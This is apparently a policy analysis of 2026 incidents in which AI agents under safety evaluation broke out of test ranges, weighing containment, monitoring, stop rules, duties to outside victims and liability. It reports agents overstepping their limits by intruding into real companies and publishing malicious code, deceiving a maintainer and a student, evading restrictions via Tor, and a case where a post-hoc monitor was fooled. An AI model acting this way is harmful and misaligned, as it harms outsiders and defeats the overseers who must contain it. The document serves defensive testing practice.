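Evaluators could measure how much fidelity a test loses when network access is restricted. They could run the same cyber range with open access, with an allowlist and with no access, using consenting or simulated targets, and compare the scores. Irregular gives no figure for how much fidelity a closed test loses. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that tests can still be useful with them, and it is now adding them to its cyber ranges. The case for unrestricted access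 looks weak until someone shows that restrictions cause a large loss of fidelity.

### Barriers that hold when the safeguards are off

Safeguards-off testing removes the first obstacles to a harmful action, so the tester needs limits that work whatever the model decides to do. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend monitoring four layers:

- the model itself, including its reasoning and outputs
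- the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools
- the host, which is the machine that runs the agent
- the network that links the machine to everything else

AISI had a barrier at the host layer but had left open the network layer, which protects outsiders. A more general reason for the gap, according to Irregular, is that most security systems protect an organisation from attackers outside it, while few existing tools protect the rest of the world from an automated attacker inside.

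The agencies also recommend tight limits on communication between agents, and single-use infrastructure, meaning that the tester uses fresh machines for each run and discards them afterwards. Both measures would have helped at OpenAI, where agents left notes for each other in a shared service. Fresh machines alone would not have helped at AISI, where agents passed messages through a public website.

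The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the four layers leave out identity: the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. The logs of those systems are also independent evidence, because the agent does not write them. He is mainly concerned with companies that deploy agents or fall victim to them. The omission matters little in a sealed range, where the agent has no real accounts, but it matters more once the agent is online. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers during AISI's test, and those providers would hold some of the records of how it used them. The agencies cover some of this elsewhere by asking testers to limit access in advance and to revoke any credentials that an agent has used in an incident.

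Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may stop being true as models become stronger. That is a reason to add independent barriers, so that one mistake is not enough to let an agent out.

### Why monitoring is hard

Neither Irregular nor AISI caught its incidents with a purpose-built monitor. AISI is now introducing one that tracks an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. Good monitors are hard to build because harmful runs are usually rare.

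Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only one alarm in 236 would be real. If a person needed ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take 236 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless run in 23,500.

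The same monitor would have raised ten real alarms and about one false alarm at AISI, where agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

| Set of runs | Harmful runs | False alarms at 1% | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July search (141,006 runs) | 6 | about 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 simulations at Irregular's stated upper limit | 1 | about 100 | 1% |
| AISI's cyber range test (122 runs) | 10 | about 1 | 90% |

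Anthropic's first search was incomplete and AISI's runs influenced each other, so neither figure gives a dependable rate for future tests. The contrast is still useful for planning. A person can, and probably should, watch every run of a small test with open internet access and no filters, but this is impossible for a hundred thousand routine simulations.

Long runs make the problem worse. The calculation assumes one verdict per run, but a live monitor has to judge each step, and Irregular's incidents usually came after hundreds of turns. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 95% of harmless 300-step runs (1 − 0.99^300). To keep false alarms down to 1% of these runs, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 30,000.

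A second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms. If it dismisses 99% of them and keeps all the real ones, Anthropic's 1,416 alarms shrink to about 20, six of them real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and two copies of the same model may well make the same ones. For incident analysis, the agencies want people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused the incident. In Anthropic's larger search, by contrast, Claude checked the transcripts of Claude models.

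It also helps to monitor whether traffic is going to an address outside the test range. Irregular explains that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions in a cyber test, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Outside traffic is much easier to identify and should almost never occur in a closed network, so an alarm based on it would produce few false positives. With open internet access, outside traffic becomes normal and the alarm stops being useful. Restricting the network therefore improves monitoring as well as containment.

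The agencies suggest "canaries" for a similar reason. A canary is a marker, such as a fake file or password, that the tester places where no agent should be able to go. If an agent touches it, the tester knows the agent has left its intended bounds without having to interpret its motives.

According to Johnson, METR's president Chris Painter told Congress in October that frontier developers depend almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Irregular agrees that manual review is insufficient but still considers it necessary, and is expanding it. An AI monitor reads text written by the agent it monitors, so the agencies tell testers to treat that text as a possible attack on the monitor, to keep monitoring processes and logs out of the agent's reach, and to have both people and AI systems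 try to defeat the monitor before anyone depends on it.

### Stop conditions

An alarm is of little use unless someone stops the evaluation in response. At OpenAI, nobody stopped the evaluation in the 13 days between the first sign of suspicious scanning and the start of the intrusion into Hugging Face.

The agencies want each organisation to write down in advance how it will respond to defined scenarios and to build systems that enforce those responses automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the events that should trigger a shutdown policy include unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering. If a monitor fails silently, a dangerous run looks the same as an uneventful one, so the test should stop until the monitor works again.

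Automation matters because agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, as participants in a NIST workshop warned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Even AISI's quick response took about an hour, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Under the agencies' practices, the system automatically shuts down the affected run and pauses similar agents, and people investigate afterwards.

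False alarms also do less harm here than in most areas of security. A bank that shuts down its payment system by mistake harms its customers, whereas an evaluator that stops a harmless simulation can usually run it again. In the example above, automatic stops would interrupt 1% of the runs. These would tend to be the ones in which the model was most aggressive, and perhaps most skilful, so discarding them could make the model look less capable than it is. An evaluator can reduce this bias by pausing the run, having a person inspect it, and resuming it if nothing is wrong. If it can't do this, it should report the stopped runs separately.

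The evaluator and the developer should settle in their agreement who has the authority to order a stop when they disagree. The stop mechanism must work immediately, without relying on the agent or on anything the agent can alter.

### After the run

Switching off the agent's machine may not end what the agent started, because an agent can have access to several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop in May discussed this difficulty. Besides isolating the machine, the tester has to revoke the credentials the agent used, look for copies or scheduled tasks that could restart its work, and check whether similar agents did the same thing. AISI stopped its runs and also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

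Anything an agent leaves outside the testing environment has to be cleaned up separately. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there. Cleaning up is partly a courtesy, but leftovers can also undermine the next test, as they did at AISI. Testers therefore need to record every account, file and message an agent creates, and confirm that each is gone before the next test.

That record comes from the logs, which the agencies say should be time-stamped, protected against undetected changes, and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including its reasoning and any actions that the controls rejected. Rejected actions are especially useful because they show what the agent tried to do but couldn't, and an evaluator that reviews only successful actions would miss these warning signs.

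Evaluators also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. Anthropic found its January incident in August. A false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to the Mitiga executive. An evaluator that deleted its logs after a month would have had little to search in either case. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which it can do only where the records survive.

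A model may act differently when a test is rerun, so an evaluator cannot rely on a rerun to show what happened the first time. Participants in the NIST workshop raised this as a problem for investigators. It also affects how testers check a repair. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it, but one successful replay proves little, because the model may stop by itself that time. A tester would need many replays, and should check that the barrier holds whenever the model tries to get out.

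Before restarting, the tester should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown systems work, and write down what risk remains and why the organisation accepts it. The agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart, once they have been briefed on the risks. Irregular has gone a little further by setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. This seems worthwhile, given that its engineers had checked the company name and still missed the match.

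### Biological tests

Most of these controls are designed for an agent that does something nobody asked for, but in a typical biological test the danger is that the model does what the evaluator asks. For example, SecureBio might ask a version of the model without safeguards for a genetic sequence that evades DNA screening. If the model provides one, no SI control incident has occurred under the US definition, because the tester instructed the action. But the test environment now contains hazardous information, and the main risk is that it leaks through a careless employee, a stolen laptop or an overly detailed report.

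How the model's answers are stored therefore matters more than network barriers around the agent. An evaluator can encrypt the answers, keep them apart from ordinary project files, and limit access to the few people who score them. The evaluator also has to keep track of copies. When the model runs on the developer's computers, the answers also pass through the developer's systems, so OpenAI's willingness not to retain an evaluator's data can protect safety as well as confidentiality. If a second AI model scores the answers, its provider may hold another copy.

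Keeping complete logs for months, as advised for cyber tests, is riskier after a biological test because it gives people more time to steal dangerous information. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the scores and a record of who saw what for a long time, but delete the dangerous parts of the answers once the scorers and the developer have finished with them. The evaluator would then lose some ability to recheck its results, so it should decide which answers to keep before the test starts.

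Biological and cyber tests are also becoming more alike. If a biological test lets an agent send emails or order materials, the agent could affect outsiders much as it could in a cyber test. The US agencies already count unauthorised messages to outside parties and unauthorised financial transactions as possible control incidents. A biological test of this kind would need network limits, live monitoring and stop conditions as well as secure storage.

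Stopping a test quickly helps much less in an ordinary question-and-answer test than in a test of an agent. An evaluator can shut down an agent mid-attack and often undo part of the damage, but nobody can recall a dangerous sequence after it has spread. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the test begins who will see the answers and in how much detail.

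## What is owed to outside organisations that a test may affect?

The developer and the evaluator choose to take part in a test and can weigh its risks beforehand, but the outsiders it affects have no such choice. In 2026 these outsiders included the owner of a little-known domain, the code-hosting platform GitHub, the Python package registry PyPI, and programmers who maintain free software.

Harm can also spread from one organisation to others. A security company's scanner ran the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, although the model had no information about the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face also compromised assets belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. A test may also expose people's data. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from the real company it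 broke into. Those users had no dealings with Anthropic or Irregular, and probably only the breached company could find and warn them.

### How outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems without help. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still did not know whose AI was responsible.

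According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. Four days later, it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that its own agents had carried out the attack. Tom's Hardware put the delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days. The disclosure came too late to help stop the attack, though it could still explain what had happened.

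In AISI's case, a student publicly identified the malicious code while the agent was still running, and apparently before AISI knew about it. Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, who studies computer science in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he found the code. Two accounts run by the agent told him he was wrong. He began to doubt himself, but checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and maintained that the code was malicious. He thought he was arguing with a human attacker until AISI contacted him.

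GitHub also had a warning sign. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had an account suspended after creating several malicious repositories, and appealed. GitHub presumably took it for an ordinary abusive user. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July and told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, so GitHub heard within a week of the discovery. AISI also contacted the maintainer and Demir. OpenAI heard on 3 August that its model had taken two of the actions.

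Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing. Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published, so its broader statement in the same post that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity" is not fully supported by its evidence. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but 14 systems besides the security company's ran it, and Anthropic does not mention contacting their owners.

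| Incident | Who noticed first | Tester recognised it | Outsiders heard from the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 20 July | about ten days after the attack |
| Anthropic's July disclosure, incidents from April onwards | Anthropic, in a search of old records | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation not yet reached by 30 July |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Demir (the malicious code); AISI (the wider activity) | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August |
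| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Irregular, in a review | by 29 July | by 4 August |

The testers notified outside organisations within days of learning what had happened, but it could take them months to find out. Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying the incidents, and by then the earliest incidents were at least 12 weeks old. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would not have informed those organisations any sooner. A duty to notify therefore needs to include checking for incidents, for example by searching the records of every high-risk test soon after it ends.

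### What testers have committed themselves to

Published commitments focus on keeping agents away from outsiders. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow practices that include blocking internet access by default, verifying the isolation before each evaluation, and ending any run that leaves its scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave their scope. The practices do not mention notifying or compensating outsiders if these measures fail.

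The table compares seven possible duties with what developers and evaluators promised in their public accounts of the incidents. Data-breach and incident-reporting laws may impose further duties.

| Possible duty to outsiders | Commitment in the testers' public accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoid contact | Yes: Anthropic's practices for evaluators, and the controls AISI and Irregular are adding |
| Get consent where contact is foreseeable | None |
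| Notify promptly | Partial: OpenAI promised clearer notification processes but set no deadline |
| Provide usable evidence | Partial: Irregular wants an agreed framework for sharing transcripts |
| Clean up | No general promise, though AISI, Anthropic and Irregular each describe work on particular incidents |
| Compensate | None |
| Give outsiders a say in the standards | Partial: OpenAI promised talks that would include "other groups" |

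### Permission in advance: the penetration-testing model

Security companies have long carried out real attacks legally through penetration testing, in which an organisation hires specialists to break into its own systems. The client first gives written permission, without which the work could be a crime. The two sides also agree on rules of engagement, which list the systems the testers may attack, the techniques they may use, the hours when they may work, whom to call in an emergency, and what they must do if something goes wrong.

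This approach suits a cyber range because the evaluator owns the range and can authorise an attack on it. But permission covers only what belongs to whoever gives it. No contract between Anthropic and Irregular could have entitled a model to enter another company's database.

When testers can foresee that a test will involve an outside organisation, they can ask that organisation first. UK AISI expected its agents to download tools, and GitHub is one of the most obvious places to get them. UK AISI reports that GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. AISI could have approached GitHub beforehand to agree on which accounts the agents would use, what they could do with them, and whom each side should call. This would take some work, but the same few platforms are likely to come up in many tests.

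However, GitHub could not have consented on behalf of the programmers who use it. An evaluator who wants to test an attack on a software project needs its maintainers' agreement, or could set up a new project and pay people to maintain it. Telling the maintainers the exact date would spoil a test of deception, but they could agree to an attack at some point within a few months. Companies that test their employees with fake phishing emails already do something similar.

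Evaluators cannot get consent in advance when nobody can predict the target. According to SC Media, the AISI agent chose its victim partly because the domain in his email address also appeared in a record of internet addresses on the agent's test machine. No evaluator would have thought to ask for his consent beforehand. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, far too many to contact individually even if Anthropic had known them in advance.

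The other parts of the rules of engagement can still help an unforeseen target. Penetration testers are normally expected to stop and report it when they find themselves in a system that belongs to someone else. They also often tell the client which internet addresses their attack will come from, so that the client can distinguish it from a real one. Evaluators could similarly give the security teams of major platforms a list of their testing addresses and a telephone number that somebody always answers. If GitHub had been able to match the suspended account to such a list, it could have called AISI.

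A list of test addresses would not have identified the AISI agent every time, because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, which would also have hidden its address. Platforms might block any address on the list, which would make the test less realistic, and criminals who learned of an address might try to make their own attacks look like a test. A platform that finds a match should therefore call the evaluator, but should not let an attack continue because of the match.

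### Notice and evidence: the vulnerability-disclosure model

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to handle a security flaw that an outsider discovers. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, allows time for a fix (often 90 days), and then publishes the details. The delay protects other users, because attackers who learned of the flaw before a fix was available could exploit it.

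One part of the OpenAI incident fits this model closely. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. Willison points to the notes for a new version of Artifactory, in which JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws. JFrog could repair the product for all its customers, even though the agents had attacked only OpenAI's copy.

The 90-day disclosure model works less well when an agent has already broken into an organisation. The agent may have stolen passwords, which someone reporting a flaw in the ordinary way usually has not done, and the organisation needs to know immediately so that it can change them. It can also usually fix a weak password or an exposed page within hours, so there is little reason to allow 90 days. The tester should therefore notify the organisation privately at once, but can wait for a repair before publishing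 details.

The agent tried to get malicious code accepted into the GitHub project by lying to people. This did not depend on a software flaw, so no update can fix it. The maintainer and Demir needed to know which accounts and messages were fake. Demir also needed to know that the agent had briefly had access to the sealed environment where he ran the code.

The content of a notice matters as much as its speed. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials private. OpenAI's records of its agents' actions would have saved Hugging Face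 some of this work if OpenAI had recognised the attack sooner.

A useful notice would give the time of each action, the addresses and accounts the agent used, the credentials and data it took, and anything it changed or left behind. Anthropic gave PyPI technical details of this kind. These details matter more when the incident is old, because the affected organisation may have deleted its own logs and the tester may hold the only complete record. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns that the fullest account of such an incident may be in records that organisations do not routinely keep or monitor.

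Handing over a whole transcript is risky, since it may contain another victim's passwords or reveal how the test works. Irregular argues that evaluators and developers should agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before anything goes wrong. A sensible default would be to give each affected organisation all the material about its own systems, and only that. Developers could also arrange in advance for victims to use a model that will analyse attack logs. Hugging Face's experience suggests that victims may otherwise find the best commercial models unusable when they most need them.

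Delivering the notice can also be difficult. Anthropic was still trying to reach one organisation three days after sending its first notices. The owner of a small website may have no security contact and may well ignore a stranger who writes that an AI has broken in. Demir had particular reason to be suspicious, because fake people had just spent hours trying to mislead him. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users involved, which probably made the message more credible. When there is no such platform, the tester could go through the website's hosting company or the national cyber security agency.

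### Clean-up and compensation

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that GitHub helped AISI clean up the site and suspended the account that AISI's agent had created. In the other cases, the affected organisations did much of the cleanup themselves. PyPI removed the package, and Hugging Face had cleaned up before OpenAI offered to help.

The tester should agree on repairs with the owner of an affected system before going back into it. Going in without permission would be a second unauthorised entry, and the owner may want to examine the damage first. Deleting things too quickly can also destroy evidence, so the tester should save a copy of everything. Reuters was able to confirm Demir's account partly because archived copies of the GitHub messages survived. The tester should immediately remove any public material that is still dangerous. If a model has deleted records, as Opus 4.7 did, the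 tester's logs might help the owner restore them.

None of the testers' public accounts offers compensation. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but the fixes it lists concern its own tests and suppliers. Hugging Face had staff working around the clock and brought in outside forensic specialists, and Demir gave his time for free. Paying someone like him would have a precedent, since many software companies reward outsiders who report flaws in their products.

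Some victims had very poor security, and a criminal might have got in anyway. This could reduce what a tester owes for lost data, but it is not a reason for the victim to pay to investigate somebody else's test. A small nonprofit evaluator may be unable to afford a large claim. If victims had to prove fault in court, many would not bother, because a loss such as a maintainer's weekend is real but small. It would be simpler for the developer to pay reasonable investigation and repair costs promptly, whoever was at fault, and settle later with the evaluator over who bears them. This would also give testers a financial reason to prevent such incidents.

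### How much to make public

There are good reasons to withhold some information. Describing a flaw before it is fixed can help other attackers use it, and naming a small company with weak passwords makes it a target. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Early accounts can also be wrong, and investigations may be ongoing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded more detail after OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after completing its review, and did so on 26 August.

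The events of July are the best argument for publishing early. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, OpenAI reportedly did not realise what its agents had done until Hugging Face published its post on 16 July. OpenAI's own disclosure five days later prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found break-ins at two organisations that had not known about them. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about another incident. Within two weeks, Hugging Face's post had helped to uncover break-ins at several other organisations. Hugging Face published it before finding out who was behind the attack and before finishing its own investigation.

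Publishing a short statement early and a technical report later would meet most of the concerns on both sides. The statement could say what kind of test went wrong and how others can check for the same problem, without naming victims or describing unfixed flaws. An investigation may justify delaying the full report, but it seldom justifies not telling the affected organisation. Delays that mainly protect the tester or its customers, such as Irregular's wait for its customers to comment first, are harder to justify.

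Affected organisations should also be free to speak publicly about what happened. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 28 July, about a month before OpenAI's report. AISI did not name Demir, and he later chose to speak to Reuters. By contrast, the company that Meta's model broke into remains anonymous. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model altered the company's internal environment. Without the company's account, the public has little information beyond Meta's. The company may have good reasons to stay silent, but a tester should never make its help conditional on that silence.

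### Who speaks for outsiders when testers write the standards?

In August, OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators, other AI developers "and other groups" to improve shared practices for high-risk tests. Affected organisations could count among the "other groups", but OpenAI did not mention them, and it is unclear whether any took part. In late August, Anthropic wrote that it would refine its practices in consultation with "external partners", which in context means the organisations that test or use its models.

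Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face, among others, about becoming an outside evaluator. Hugging Face would bring experience of investigating an attack by AI agents as the victim. But an evaluator examines one developer on terms that the developer has helped to set, and most of Anthropic's evaluators have limited rights to publish. The role would not give Hugging Face a say in the rules for everyone's tests, and it could make it harder for Hugging Face to criticise Anthropic publicly.

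A large technology company would also be a poor representative for volunteer programmers or owners of small websites. GitHub and PyPI could represent some of them, since they deal with abuse across many projects and know how to reach the maintainers. But their interests sometimes differ from those of maintainers. A platform may be satisfied once it has suspended a fake account, while the maintainer still wants to know what the agent learned about him and whether it contacted anyone else. Maintainers would need to take part themselves and be paid for their time, because the other participants would be attending as part of their jobs. Owners of small websites have no obvious organisation to represent them, so a national cyber security agency may have to do it. This would need some care in Britain, where the evaluator whose agents attacked outsiders was also part of the government.

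## How should developers and evaluators divide responsibility?

In a high-risk evaluation, the developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to lower, while the evaluator builds the environment and usually runs the test. Each knows things the other doesn't, and each can easily assume the other has checked the rest.

Something like this happened between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It says either company could have noticed the fault by reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. They also had time to notice, since each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to details Anthropic added in September.

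It is unclear who ran these tests. Anthropic describes them as evaluations it regularly runs before a release, in environments its partner built. Irregular describes running simulations on its customers' models itself. Both descriptions may be accurate for different parts of the work, but an agreement containing only "the evaluator runs the test" would leave unclear who is responsible for each part.

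### The case for each allocation

The simplest rule would make the evaluator responsible for the test environment, because the evaluator built it. Irregular's engineers chose the fictional company name and set up the network, and they could have checked either more easily than anyone at Anthropic. A supplier like Irregular also serves several developers, so fixing a problem there protects all of them. The rule also helps keep evaluators independent, because a developer that inspects every detail of a test in advance could prepare its model for the test or press for an easier one.

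The developer knows the model better than the evaluator does. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier models, and only Anthropic had the training records that might explain it. The strength a barrier needs depends on the model it contains. The developer also sets the timetable, so it seems unfair to put all the blame on an evaluator for skipping checks it had no time to run in a few days of access.

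Alternatively, the developer could be responsible for its model wherever the model runs. The developer trained it, agreed to lower its safeguards, and can usually afford to pay for the damage. According to Anthropic, the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July, so the decision to test without such filters mattered a great deal. The developer can also normally cut off access, because evaluators usually reach the model through the developer's interface, and the developer can close that interface even if every monitor on the evaluator's side has failed. This rule would also give developers a reason to train models that don't attack outsiders, which evaluators can't do for them.

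A developer that carries all the risk will want to control the whole test. It could reject a realistic scenario or a critical evaluator and claim it was being prudent. It could hardly inspect a classified government test. Evaluators would also have less reason to be careful. UK AISI opened the internet connection on purpose, so it would be odd to hold only Anthropic and OpenAI responsible for that decision.

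Under a third arrangement, both developer and evaluator are accountable, and a written agreement assigns each task to one of them. This fits the outside incidents of 2026 best, because each required both a model that would attack and an environment that allowed it. Raftari similarly argues that testers need assurance about the complete system, including the model, its tools, the people with authority over it, and the external partners. The obvious danger of sharing responsibility is that neither party takes it, which is more or less how the misunderstanding arose. A clause saying that "both parties will ensure isolation" would be worthless. The agreement has to specify who tests the connection, who reviews the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

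A contract that lists each party's tasks seems the best of these arrangements for preventing incidents. Victims shouldn't have to study that contract to get compensation, so the developer could still pay them first and then use the list to settle with the evaluator.

### A worked example

The table below shows what such an agreement might contain. It isn't an existing standard, and other divisions could work as well. The last column compares this example with the public accounts of Irregular's tests of Claude.

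| Task | Who does it | Who checks it | What happened in the Irregular tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving lowered safeguards | Developer | Evaluator explains why the test needs it | Anthropic tested without its usual cyber safeguards |
| Verifying isolation | Evaluator, from the agent's own machine | Developer, before it unlocks the model | Neither company found the open connection |
| Instructing the model | Evaluator drafts the scope | Developer compares the final prompt with the environment | Anthropic's prompt wrongly said there was no internet, and set no scope |
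| Watching logs | Evaluator, during the run | Developer, through its own interface | Neither company noticed the attacks during the runs |
| Ordering a stop | Either one, alone | Both must agree to restart | Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, after the attacks |
| Notifying victims | Evaluator | Developer steps in after one day | Anthropic contacted them once it knew |
| Publishing | Each, on its own part | The other may correct errors but not block | Anthropic on 30 July, Irregular in August |

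Anthropic clearly owned the decision to lower safeguards. Verifying isolation, setting the scope and watching the logs had no clear owner. (The contract between the companies isn't public, so it may have assigned these tasks to somebody who then didn't do them. For an outsider the result is the same.)

Anthropic writes that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. If so, the developer should also ask for proof of containment before lowering any safeguards.

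The instructions went wrong in a slightly different way. Anthropic's prompt made a factual claim about a network that Irregular had set up. Both companies seem to have contributed to the information given to the model about the exercise, but neither compared the finished instructions with the finished environment. It would be sensible for whoever controls the network to supply any statement about it, and for the other side to read the whole prompt before the first run.

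The evaluator should be responsible for notifying victims, even though Anthropic did it in July. Models from several of Irregular's customers targeted the same real domain, and Irregular could have sent the owner one notice that covered all of them. If each developer contacts the owner separately, a small company may get several alarming letters about what it sees as one problem. The developer still needs to step in if the evaluator is slow, because an evaluator may delay reporting its own embarrassing mistake.

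The table would need changes for a government institute. UK AISI explains that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable developers' cyber filters. If that is a standing permission, a developer may never learn that a particular test combines disabled filters with open internet access. The developer could prevent this without seeing the details of a secret test. It could limit the permission to closed networks and ask for a separate request whenever a test needs the open internet.

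### Who can stop a test?

Either party should be able to stop a test without asking the other, since stopping one by mistake usually does little harm. The evaluator can shut down the machines and the developer can cut off the model, so the test can still be stopped if one method fails or one organisation's staff are asleep.

A developer could misuse its power to stop a test by ending one that was about to produce embarrassing results, but limiting this abuse seems better than taking the power away. Standards could require the developer to give its reason in writing, and could give the evaluator the right to publish that the developer stopped the test and when. A developer that stopped several tests just as the results turned bad would then face questions about why.

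The authority to stop an evaluation doesn't help if nobody thinks it is their job to use it. OpenAI needed no other organisation's permission to stop its cyber evaluations, and an internal team had already seen agents getting online in May, according to Raftari. When the agents' activity later caused an outage, responders removed the compromised system and revoked credentials, but the evaluations resumed before anyone had connected the warning signs. Someone therefore also needs to be responsible for the decision to restart, ideally someone who isn't waiting for the test results. At AISI, by contrast, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the security alert. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

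When a developer or evaluator orders a stop, it should tell the other within hours, because each works with other organisations that may be running the same risk. A phone call is enough. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents three days after identifying them. Irregular also supplied environments to other developers, who could have kept using the faulty scenario during those days. AISI told OpenAI six days after stopping its runs, and in the meantime OpenAI could not warn other evaluators who might have been giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same freedom.

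### What the developers changed

OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to third-party testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, and a clearer process for reporting and escalating incidents. This is a good list of topics and overlaps with most of the table above, but OpenAI didn't say which duties it would take on itself. The agreements with outside assessors that it announced in November, as ITPro describes them, concern work on OpenAI's own models and systems and don't settle who checks the network in someone else's cyber range.

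Anthropic went further and paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. By 31 August it had resumed the external tests under a set of practices that it asked every tester with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its big security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

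Some of the practices go beyond the isolation and monitoring rules that other testers have announced. Before a test, the evaluator should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator should also confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This small change would have helped in July. If a model is told it has no internet access and then finds that it does, it has a reason to think the internet is fake, but an instruction not to use the internet would apply whatever the model believes.

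In effect, Anthropic sets the rules and its evaluators do most of what they require. Anthropic addresses the practices to partners, so the partner presumably verifies that the network is isolated, and Anthropic doesn't promise to look at the proof. A version of the old gap remains, because an evaluator that wrongly believes its network is closed may also report that it has verified the isolation.

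The practices also take time. Anthropic would like evaluators to do the escape testing "at length" before they begin, but Irregular's usual turnaround for a whole evaluation is 48 to 72 hours. Unless the developer supplies the model earlier, evaluators will have to shorten either the safety checks or the test. Someone at the developer should therefore be responsible for allowing enough time or postponing the test.

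In September, Anthropic tested its monitors on the July incidents. The new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic was testing its own tools on incidents it already knew about, so the live monitors' success is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, if they work, the developer can replace the filter that blocks all attacks with one that blocks only attacks on targets outside the scope, instead of switching protection off completely.

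### Who could be liable?

Computer-misuse laws mainly target people who break in on purpose. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a prosecutor must show that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so the prosecutor would need to prove the intent of somebody at the developer or the evaluator. Proving that looks very hard in the Irregular case, because both companies thought the machines were offline. It also looks hard in the AISI case, because staff knowingly opened the connection but authorised attacks only on the simulated networks. Some offences involving damage to computers cover recklessness about the damage, but they generally still require access or an act that the person knew was unauthorised. Staff who see an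 agent attack an outsider's computer and let it continue would be in a much worse legal position.

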